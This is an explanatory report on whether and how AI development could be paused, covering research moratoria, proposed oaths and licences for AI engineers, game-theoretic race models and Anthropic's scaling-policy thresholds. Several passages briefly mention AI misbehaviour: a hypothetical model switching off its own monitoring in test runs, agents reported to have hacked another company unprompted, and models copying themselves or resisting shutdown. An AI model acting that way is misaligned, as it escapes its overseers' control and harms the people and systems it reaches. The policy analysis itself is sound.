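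The biggest difference may have been what the scientists believed about the danger. The French thought a bomb was remote, so they saw a clear disadvantage in silence and little benefit. Many biologists thought a dangerous microbe was at least possible, and the first people it infected might be their own staff. They were closer to the milder form of the social dilemma, in which each party is willing to stop as long as the others do. The biologists' appeal also came from leaders of the field who were giving up their own experiments, whereas Joliot's group would have found the secrecy plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

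### Gene-edited babies and risky virus research

Two later restrictions on research show what happens when some of these conditions are missing. A 2023 open letter calling for an AI pause cited both as precedents. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from gene-edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. *Trust in Science* points out that, as in the 1970s, informal discussions had led to a published appeal and then a conference.

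In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had kept the work from the public, although several American scientists knew of his plans. The need to publish did not deter him, apparently because he expected admiration. Most scientists condemned him instead, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. The punishment may deter others, but it came after the children had been born with irreversible changes to their genes.

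In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the American government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread among mammals through the air. The NIH initially told researchers on 18 existing projects to stop, then exempted several of them. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the government had a new procedure for reviewing such proposals. Officials did not need every virologist to agree to the pause, because they controlled the grants, but it did not bind laboratories that used private or foreign money.

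## Oaths and licences proposed for AI developers

American officials could pause risky virus research because they paid for much of it. No government agency has that power over the leading AI companies, which get their money from investors and customers. Some reformers have therefore tried to influence the people who build the systems, either with an oath that appeals to their consciences or with a licence they could lose.

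### The proposed oaths

In *The Future Computed* (2018), Microsoft executives Brad Smith and Harry Shum asked whether coders might one day take a Hippocratic oath and answered that it "could make sense". They did not propose any wording, and they thought it unrealistic to rely on ethical principles without new laws. According to Microsoft's *5 takeaways from Brad Smith’s speech at the RISE conference* (2018), Smith asked an audience in Hong Kong that July whether people wanted a future in which only ethical people create ethical AI, or one in which the law requires it. An oath mainly affects people who take promises seriously, and they are probably not the developers a regulator worries about most.

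Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, found the idea in Microsoft's book and drafted an oath in March 2018. He wanted university students to recite it before graduation, according to VentureBeat's *For the sake of us all AI practitioners need a Hippocratic oath*. Developers who take the oath promise to prevent harm where possible and to avoid playing God. It ends by reminding them that data are not "mere zeros and ones" but human beings, whose freedom, family or economic stability the software may affect.

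In the 2021 paper *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?*, Nikolaos Siafakas, a professor of chest medicine at the University of Crete, proposes a version that demands much more. Scientists would swear never to use AI to develop lethal weapons, and to act against corrupt practices even when their own lives are in danger. Those who break the oath could lose the right to work in AI. Siafakas hopes that regulators, and eventually a treaty and a world court, will back the oath. He also expects it to protect scientists from malicious employers, but it is unclear how it would do so without those institutions.

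Matjaž Gams, a computer scientist in Slovenia, lists seven duties in *The Oath of Researchers and Developers* (2025) and gives examples of each to try to avoid vagueness. The duties include benefiting humanity, weighing the effects of one's work on society and telling the truth openly. Under the oath, researchers should refuse to join commercial AI projects that risk harming users, and should take precautions even if there is only a slight chance that a new system will go wrong. They may do military work unless the harm clearly outweighs the benefit, but they may not build fully autonomous weapons for use on people or give AI a decisive role in using nuclear bombs.

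The sixth duty in Gams's oath is to insist on removing colleagues who do not follow the oath from scientific ranks, and in extreme cases from all positions. His examples of people who fall short include researchers who deny that there are two biological sexes and a magazine editor who mocked voters after an American election. Critics of earlier scientists' oaths feared that someone would use them to police opinions, and they have a good argument here, because an AI developer who builds safe systems could still break this oath by what they say about politics.

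Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, had the idea for her own oath for AI engineers at the ceremony where her son recited a medical oath. Suskind (2025), in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*, calls it the Hinton Oath, after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has warned that AI could escape human control. Engineers promise to name the sources of their training data, to build no deepfakes and to ask before deployment who benefits and who bears the risks. They also promise not to create tools "that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed". Taken literally, this would forbid companies from publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Suskind presents her text as a starting point and may not have intended such a ban.

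The newest text is the Oxford Oath, a public draft from a group of mostly Christian academics. In OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, practitioners promise to bring "optimism and caution" to their work, to make it governable and to build with restraint. They can swear before God or by their own conscience. Signers of a companion letter commit to using wisdom in voicing their conscience when it conflicts with their work, and acknowledge that some people have much less power to speak out than others. By May 2026 the letter had 97 confirmed signatories, according to OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI*, but signing the letter is not the same as taking the oath.

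### What the oaths would ask of an engineer

Two conscientious engineers could take any one of these oaths and still disagree about whether to release a model. For example, an engineer might find that a new model switched off its own monitoring in 2 of 1,000 test runs, when her company plans to release it on Friday, before a rival releases a similar one. Under Etzioni's oath she promises to prevent harm, but she may believe that the rival's model is more dangerous. Under Gams's oath she must take precautions, which could mean delaying the release or adding a line to the user manual. Suskind's oath forbids the release if the model cannot be overseen, so she has to decide whether a failure rate of 0.2% means that it can't be. Under the Oxford Oath she promises to make her work governable, which raises the same question.

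For *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, D’Agostino (2022) interviewed Daniel Roy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, who called the analogy with medicine "too impoverished" to guide AI research. John Nosta, who sat on a Google health advisory board, told her that an oath felt more like a "feel good" tactic than a practical solution.

Lyndon Drake, a theologian and former banker who leads the Oxford project, defends the oath's lack of detail. In El País' *El reverendo que quiere poner límites a la IA* (2026), he says that the oath prescribes no particular actions because it should guide moral reflection however the technology changes, and that he wants it to last for centuries. He expects it to work partly because colleagues who have taken it can challenge each other's conduct. He also thinks society needs laws.

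An oath that named today's safety tests would soon be out of date, but in the online experiments, honesty pledges worked best when they named the act in which people might cheat. A short oath could leave the details to a separate code that experts revise every year, which is roughly how medicine does it. An engineer could then promise to follow the current rule on, for example, models that disable their monitoring. Someone would still have to write that rule and give engineers a reason to obey it when their managers object.

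### Sharma's proposal for a licensed profession

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants a profession of AI engineers to write such rules and the law to enforce them. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she proposed that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. She thinks the main problem is that engineers either do not know how to build better systems or have employers who tell them not to.

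Sharma opens with the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19, in which developers produced hundreds within months. One team built, tested and deployed a system within four weeks, and sixteen hospitals used it to screen 1,300 patients a day. Reviewers later examined 62 models that used chest images to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course, and found none fit for clinical use. Under Sharma's proposal, basic errors in a product that lives depend on would be malpractice. But a licence for commercial products would not cover a university team that gave its tool away.

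*Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) describes a system in which Congress or the states would pass a law that requires a licence and creates a licensing body made up of AI engineers.

- **Training:** applicants would need to meet academic requirements at accredited universities. The licensing body could add an exam, work experience and continuing education.
- **Standards:** the profession would write a binding code of conduct and technical guidelines, and update them as methods improve.
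- **Discipline:** colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer, for example for failing to check training data for privacy violations. A board could respond with probation, a fine, suspension or the loss of the licence.
- **Malpractice:** people who suffer harm could sue the engineer whose careless work caused it.

Malpractice law would protect engineers as well as expose them to liability. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, but in a malpractice case it decides whether the defendant followed the profession's customary practice, which experts describe in testimony. A patient whose broken leg heals shorter than the other cannot win on that evidence alone. Similarly, an engineer who had run all the standard tests would have a defence if the model later caused harm.

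The same rule would help an engineer resist pressure from her employer. Suppose a manager tells her to skip a standard safety test to meet a deadline. Today she can object, but the manager can overrule her. Under Sharma's proposal, she could answer that skipping the test would be malpractice, that she could lose her licence and that the company would be liable for forcing her. A more obedient colleague would face the same risks. The company would probably also pay for her malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give it another reason not to pressure her into malpractice.

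This protection depends on the profession having a standard that the manager is asking her to break. Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, suggested in 2020 that courts could treat software engineers as professionals in malpractice cases. But Sharma acknowledges that he doubts this suits AI engineers, because their field is young and has no agreed standards. She replies that these are reasons to create a profession, which would force the field to mature. She argues that other professions began with crude rules against the worst practices and refined them over time.

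Sharma's reply works for familiar errors. Statisticians have long agreed that developers should test a medical model on patients outside its training data, so a court could easily fault a team that didn't. Choi's doubt is stronger for newer dangers. If experts disagree about how to test whether a model will resist being shut down, a court has no custom to apply. And if every company skips a useful test, skipping it becomes the custom, and the malpractice rule protects the engineers who skip it. To prevent this, the licensing body would have to set standards above current practice, against the wishes of the companies that employ its members.

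Sharma's emphasis had shifted somewhat by October 2026, when Gosier interviewed her for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (2026). That summer OpenAI's agents had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face on their own, and Sharma admitted that she had not expected rogue AI so soon. She still wanted a licensed profession whose members could dissent from an order without resigning. But she warned that this would not be a quick fix like passing a licensing law, and that the engineers who build the products first needed ways to meet freely and share what they know.

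She also told Gosier that slowing down was important, but that the United States would not do it unless competitor countries agreed. She said American laboratories could slow down, but China was producing comparably powerful models and had little incentive to stop without a multilateral agreement.

If she is right, this limits what her own proposal can achieve. Few politicians would notice if American engineers delayed a model by days or weeks to document their decisions or repeat a doubtful test. But if a professional standard held back a model for a year, Congress could weaken the licensing law in the name of competition with China, much as California and North Carolina changed their laws when doctors got in the way of executions.

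### From the developer's dilemma to the company's

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, go further, claiming that licensing can solve the companies' problem as well as the developers'. They imagine a developer who discovers that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Correcting it would make the product perform less well, so her managers ignore her and may threaten to replace her. The three researchers generalised this example from developers who had approached them at conferences, often to ask whether they should risk their jobs.

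Their argument has four steps:

1. As a member of society, a developer wants AI to be ethical, but as an employee she needs to keep her job. When her employer's interests conflict with society's, she has to choose.
2. If she refuses, the company can give the work to somebody else. She would pay a high price and probably change nothing, so it is unrealistic to expect her to refuse.
3. If everyone who develops medium- or high-risk systems must hold a licence and follow the same code, her replacement would refuse too. She can then refuse safely, and she could lose her licence if she gives in.
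4. A company that cannot find developers for unethical work cannot do it, and neither can its competitors. No company loses by behaving well, so the companies' own dilemma disappears.

The first two steps are plausible, though a sought-after researcher can leave one company and quickly find work at another. The third relies on the same mechanism as the engineer's seal. The fourth is much weaker, because it requires nearly all developers everywhere to refuse and companies to need them.

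A code is better at stopping large projects than small ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 95% of licensed developers would refuse a certain job. If the job takes ten people, the company would have to approach about 200 developers, on average, to find ten who agreed. That would take time, and one of the other 190 would probably report it. If the job takes only one person, the company would have to approach about 20.

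AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a company that would once have needed ten engineers willing to do harmful work might manage with one or two and some software agents. Agents hold no licence that could be revoked. A company can train them to refuse such work, but the refusal then depends on the company that the professional code is supposed to restrain.

The law could deal with this by requiring a licence for decisions instead of for coding. A company might need a licensed engineer's signature before it trained or released a powerful model, no matter who or what had written the code. Sharma suggests something similar when she compares AI engineers to attending physicians, who approve the final product. The law would also have to limit the company's choice of signatory, because otherwise the company would need to find only one engineer willing to sign.

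Licensing is harder to make work across countries. If every licensed American developer refused to train a certain model, no American company would gain an advantage over another, but all of them could fall behind a company in China. American companies could also move the work to a country that required no licence. Strümke and colleagues recognise this problem and call for international institutions, but they do not explain why a state that hopes to gain from the race would join them.

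Strümke and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that the companies' dilemma can disappear only if the developers' dilemma does. If a law makes every carmaker in a market meet the same emissions limit, no carmaker loses sales to a dirtier competitor, whatever its engineers think. Strümke and colleagues object that companies look for loopholes in such rules. Volkswagen broke them outright, and it needed engineers to write the software that cheated emissions tests. This supports a more modest claim, that laws on companies are harder to evade when developers can safely refuse to help. Strümke and colleagues accept that such laws are necessary.

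### How far AI development resembles medicine

All these proposals borrow from medicine. Mittelstadt (2019) questioned the comparison in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, by which time at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI. He identified four things that medicine has and AI development lacks. A licence would help with some of them more than others.

Doctors and patients may disagree about treatment, but both want the patient to get better. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty to their patients, which is a legal duty to put the patients' interests first. Companies that develop AI, and their employees, owe that duty to shareholders. A licensing law could require developers to put the public first, as civil engineers' codes do, but members of the public can have conflicting interests. A hiring tool, for example, affects an employer and hundreds of applicants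 who want the same job, and a duty to all of them does not determine whose interests should prevail.

Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847 and has revised it as values changed. Abuses such as the Nazi experiments led to new rules for research. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never meet the people their systems harm. A licence cannot create a tradition, but disciplinary rulings could gradually build a record of what counts as careless work if employers reported difficult cases, which the Dutch banks seldom did.

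The third gap is the lack of methods for turning principles into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees and review boards that apply general principles to particular cases. AI developers have principles such as fairness, but people understand fairness in conflicting ways. A bank's model could approve the same share of men and women for loans, or it could apply the same standard of expected repayment to everyone. If expected repayment differs between the groups, the model usually cannot do both. A licensing body could make developers record which they chose and why, but testing their competence would not settle which choice is fair.

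A licence would help most with accountability. A professional association such as the ACM can expel a member who breaks its code, but the member can keep working. With a mandatory licence, expulsion could end a career. Even then, investigators would often struggle to trace a failure to one person, because perhaps nobody on the team understands the whole system. Mittelstadt nevertheless recommended considering licences for developers of high-risk systems and suggested starting with products such as facial recognition for the police.

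His comparison may overrate medicine, whose licensing boards do not always use their powers. It also treats the four gaps as common to all AI development, though they vary a great deal. A team that builds software to detect tumours works for identifiable patients and can borrow medicine's standards, but a team that trains a general-purpose model cannot know most of what people will use it for. Licensing would therefore be easier to introduce for specialised medical AI than for the most powerful general models, which most worry advocates of a slowdown.

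### Who would need a licence, and who would take the blame

A licensing law would have to define an AI engineer. D'Agostino points out that AI researchers come from fields as different as agriculture, finance and the military, and many already belong to another profession. A radiologist who adapts a model to her own hospital's scans is arguably building AI. Sharma would let the licensing body define the work, so that the definition could change with the technology. A narrow definition would let companies rename jobs to avoid the licence requirement, while a broad one would require licences from thousands of people who pose little danger. A rule about who may approve a model's release would reduce this problem considerably, since only a few people make that decision.

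Licensed engineers would also gain from keeping others out. When a law reduces the number of people who may do a job, those who still qualify tend to earn more, and a talented programmer without a degree may lose the chance to compete. The failed American licence for software engineers did not have this effect because employers could ignore it, but a compulsory one might. Sharma argues that licensing people is better for competition than licensing companies or products, since engineers could take their credentials to a start-up. That may be true, but each new start-up is also another competitor in the race. Strümke and colleagues warn that large technology companies could influence the codes by funding the organisations that write them. Giving some seats on the licensing body to people from outside the industry could reduce both risks.

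The last objection is that a licence makes individuals answer for the decisions of companies. Mittelstadt warns that professional codes conveniently draw attention to unethical individuals rather than unethical organisations and business models. Something similar happened in the Dutch signature affair, in which the managers escaped discipline. Sharma would make companies liable when they force engineers to break the standards. Strümke and colleagues argue that when a developer can safely refuse, her employer and society must resolve the conflict, so she no longer faces it alone.

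These replies are convincing only if the company faces consequences. Under Sharma's proposal, a board could take away the licence of an engineer who skipped a test, but the chief executive who set the deadline might not have one. A law could close this gap by making whoever approves a release personally responsible for it, including executives who have never written code.

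## A model of the race and of what one side's restraint does

Sharma does not expect the United States to slow down unless its competitors do. Nobody can test that directly, but a simple mathematical model shows what it depends on. The model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Many later models of AI competition build on it.

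### The rules of the race

Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

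Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. The rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than D below the leader's. If the leader's level is s, the rival has two options:

- If it stays behind, it gets s × (1 − e), because the leader's AI is safe with probability s.
- If it overtakes, it does so with a safety level just under s − D, and gets almost s − D.

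The rival stays behind as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the rival to overtake is therefore D/e, up to a maximum of 1.

If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.4, the leader chooses s = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, it chooses s = 0.2, and the risk is 80%. The leader wins in both cases, but the threat of being overtaken makes it cut its precautions.

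Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule and then average the risk over random capabilities. If these are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, one of two teams leads the other by 0.2 on average. Their formulas give an average risk of 80% for an enmity of 1 and about 52% for an enmity of 0.4. The second figure is slightly above 50% because a lead of more than 0.4 cannot raise the safety level above 1.

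More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the average lead in this example shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. An exception is when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Information about capabilities can also increase the danger. If neither of the two teams knew any capabilities, even its own, the risk at an enmity of 1 would be 70% instead of 80%. A team that knows its rival is close behind knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. A team without that information can expect the same cut to improve its chances only slightly.

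### A pledge by the leader

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider pledges, so the calculations below use their rules but are not theirs. Suppose the leader, still 0.2 ahead, makes a binding public pledge to take every precaution (s = 1) before the rival chooses its own safety level. The rival can then win with any level below 0.8. Because it also wants to avoid a disaster, it picks a level just under 0.8, which gives it a payoff of almost 0.8. Staying behind would give it 0.6 at the lower enmity and nothing at the higher one, so it overtakes in both cases.

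| Enmity | Leader's choice | Winner | Risk of disaster | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | No pledge | Leader | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | Pledge | Rival | about 20% | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 1 | No pledge | Leader | 80% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | Pledge | Rival | about 20% | 0 | 0.80 |

The pledge makes everyone much safer, but the pledger loses the race. At an enmity of 0.4, this barely lowers the pledger's expected payoff, because it values a safe victory by the rival nearly as much as a risky victory of its own. At an enmity of 1, the pledger loses its entire expected payoff.

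A leader with a smaller lead can even gain by pledging. If it is 0.1 ahead and enmity is 0.5, it can maintain a safety level of only 0.2 without a pledge, so its payoff is 0.2. With a pledge, the rival wins at a safety level of almost 0.9, and the leader's payoff is about 0.45.

All this depends on the rival also wanting safety and using the extra time to be more careful. Before the pledge, at an enmity of 0.4, the rival's safety level is 0.3, just low enough to win if the leader becomes any more careful. If the leader pledged and the rival stayed at 0.3, the rival would win and the risk would rise from 50% to 70%. A rival might do this if it thinks the danger is imaginary or does not believe the pledge.

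The number of rivals matters just as much. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of two evenly matched rivals and enmity is 0.4. If the leader pledges full safety, the other two race each other. Each undercuts the other until neither takes any precautions, and the risk rises from 50% to 100%. Real competitors would probably stop before that point, but the example shows that a leader's restraint can increase the risk when the remaining rivals are closely matched.

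A pledge from the team that is behind works better. If the weaker of two teams binds itself to full safety, the leader can take every precaution and still win, so the risk disappears. At an enmity of 0.4, the weaker team's payoff doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2018, saying that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*).

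However, the weaker team would gain by breaking its promise. By cutting its safety level to just under 0.8, it could win and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.6. A penalty of 0.2 would remove the temptation. At an enmity of 1, the weaker team would get nothing by keeping its promise, so the penalty would have to be 0.8.

### One laboratory's restraint and a rule for all

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses a model to compare one laboratory's restraint with a common rule. Three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Being early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster ruins all three. When they race, each spends 50% of its computing power on this research, and the risk of disaster is 75%.

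If one laboratory cuts this research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule binds all three to the same cut, the risk falls to 6%. One laboratory acting alone therefore achieves about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. The racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, compared with 69 months under the common rule.

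A promise to devote more computing power to safety research would also lower the risk less than it seems. If all three raised that share from 5% to 25%, they would respond to the lower danger by racing faster, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from a measurement. If the risk from racing were 25%, the common rule would reduce it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. When one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving company keeps.

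### Pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies pledges that carry a penalty for breaking them. It builds on the race model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which unsafe teams move faster and spend nothing on precautions but may lose everything in a disaster. Two teams can agree to work safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A team that then breaks the agreement is slowed down as punishment. A team that refuses to sign can take risks without punishment, but so can its opponent.

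The results depend on how likely an unsafe team is to suffer a disaster. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, the model has three ranges:

- Below a risk of about 33%, the teams are better off on the whole if they work unsafely, and they do.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if everyone worked safely, but without pledges or punishment they tend not to.
- Above 78%, self-interest is enough to make them work safely.

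Han and colleagues simulated 100 players who tended to copy whoever was doing best. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most common strategy was to sign, keep the agreement with others who signed, and punish those who broke it. At low risk, most players refused to sign and accepted the risk. Punishing all unsafe work, whether or not the player had signed, would have discouraged risks worth taking.

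However, punishment had to be effective. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some players signed to exploit the others. Punishment by an outside institution had similar results to punishment by the other team.

This supports a conditional promise, in which a company agrees to be careful only with others who agree to the same and accept a penalty. But the model assumes that the other team or the institution can see who is cheating, and that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. If a disaster also harmed the careful team or the public, refusing to sign would no longer be harmless, and some of the risks in the lowest range would not be worth taking.

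Real people may also play differently from simulated ones. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), people and leading language models played a similar race game, and the models settled on more extreme strategies than the people did.

### Races between states

Penalties like these are hard to impose on states. The political scientist Robert Trager has co-written two models of such races. In one, published in 2022 with Stafford and others, rivals can learn more about a risky technology by waiting. In the other, published in 2024, Trager, Emery-Xu and others examine how investment in safety changes when rivals do not know each other's capabilities.

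Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend Armstrong's model to two states that can either pause or race at a 15% risk of disaster. They also let a disaster be far worse than losing. The states then face one of four situations:

- Both pause, because racing is too dangerous whatever the other does.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a disaster. This is most likely when they are close together.
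- Each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, but will otherwise race.
- The leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it.

The last situation resembles the leader's pledge in the worked example, where the rival overtook because a disaster was never worse than total defeat. If the rival's own success is still worth 1 and its defeat is worth 0, as at an enmity of 1, it would let a fully careful leader win if it valued a disaster below −4. At an enmity of 0.4, where defeat is worth 0.6, it would do so if it valued a disaster below −1. But a rival this afraid of disaster would not challenge a careful leader even without a pledge.

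Most of these models include only two states. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to AGI between equal rivals, acknowledges that companies and smaller states may also take part. This matters because, as in the example with three teams, an agreement between two leading states might hold until a third came close enough to overtake them.

An agreement may also become harder to keep as computing power grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a secret breakout would take less and less time, so the two countries would need more monitoring to deter it. Eventually the monitoring could cost more than both were willing to pay. This happens sooner when the countries are evenly matched. Cheaper monitoring and a faster response to cheating would make the agreement last longer.

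### Which game describes AI

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between states as a Prisoner's Dilemma, the strict form of the social dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But this formula has no term for the harm a disaster would do to the state itself. The conclusion therefore follows from the assumption that states care only about relative power, which may be true of some governments but which the model does not show to be true of any.

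Askell and colleagues think companies may be in a more hopeful position. They argue that a company should cooperate if doing so has the higher expected payoff, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. In the milder form of the social dilemma, a company gets 3 if both stop, 2 if it alone keeps going, 1 if both keep going and 0 if it alone stops. If p is the probability that the other stops, the expected payoff is 3p for stopping and 2p + (1 − p) for keeping going, so the company should stop if p is above one half.

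Game theorists call this milder form a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A company that trusts the other to stop has reason to stop too, unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where it would still gain by continuing. Cooperation becomes easier if a company loses less by stopping alone. If the payoff for stopping alone rose from 0 to 0.5, a company would need only a one-in-three chance that the other would stop. Liability law and regulation can also help by making it less profitable to neglect safety while others are careful.

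*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These statements are weak evidence that either man would support a pause, because nobody could hold them to their word while no such agreement was on offer.

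In Fudenberg and Koh's model, stopping is permanent and the danger comes from developing the technology further. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both eventually stop. But both may continue until there is a disaster if they find out too slowly, or if each thinks the other is likely to be reckless and never stop. Faster detection can also tempt a firm to wait and let its rival stop first.

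*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, both firms keep pace with safety research. In between, either outcome is possible, and a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead. If firms can hide their newest models for too long, cooperation can break down, because a firm that cheats can build a large lead before its rival responds.

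This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to what others do. Over a longer race, teams can use the same information about a rival's progress to detect cheating in time to respond. Inspectors might also be able to confirm that a company has paused without revealing how capable its unreleased models are.

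Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warn that describing AI as a race is itself dangerous because it can encourage developers to cut corners. They acknowledge that the competition is real, since companies were already competing for researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. In the worked example, if such talk raised enmity from 0.4 to 1, the risk would rise from 50% to 80% even if no one's capability changed.

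Some of the people who talk most about a race stand to gain from the idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the idea in an essay against AI safety regulation. He may still be right about China, but his interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who would not profit from lighter rules.

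Companies and states would race in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and also in a Stag Hunt if they did not trust each other, so the current race does not settle which game they are in. A joint pause that each side could verify would be a better test. Each side would keep to it in a Stag Hunt once it was sure of the other, but would still look for a way to cheat in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

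## Company checkpoints and what became of the promise to pause

AI companies have not agreed on a joint pause that each could verify. Since 2023, though, the leading ones have published safety frameworks with checkpoints for their own models. Anthropic published the first, in which it promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with one that depends largely on what its competitors do.

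### One threshold, step by step

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current edition, sets thresholds for four dangers: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research.

1. Anthropic names the dangerous capability. If AI systems could do the work of a large research team, AI might improve so fast that the other dangers would arrive very quickly too.
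2. It sets a test. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also does so if AI capabilities improve, or if it expects them to improve, at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation.
3. It lists safeguards. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and better methods of finding ways around Claude's safeguards.
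4. Two people decide. Staff write a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, judge whether it is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission.
5. If a safeguard is missing, Anthropic has to disclose noteworthy lapses in a later report, but in most circumstances it does not have to stop.

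The policy gives an example of what twice the normal rate means. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with three times as much computing power as the year before and also gets three times as much out of each unit. Together these are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. To double the rate of progress, the company would have to fit two such years into one, which would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Under a July 2026 revision, using AI tools merely to keep progress from slowing down does not count.

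Alongside its own plans, Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a powerful state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model, and that even the developer's own chief executive could not misuse it. Anthropic writes of these measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

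The first version had no such reservation. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for a model's level. It would test a model each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to give a warning with a sixfold margin before the real danger.

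To use invented numbers, if the danger began at 600 units of computing power, the test would give a warning from 100. A model that passed at 99 units would face its next test at 396, still well short of 600. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate:

- If the test had been too sensitive, Anthropic would write a better one and amend the policy before it resumed.
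- If the model was close to the next level, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights and consider deleting them.

Under the promise, Anthropic had to have security measures in place before it continued training a model, and had to apply other measures whether its own staff or customers were using the model. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

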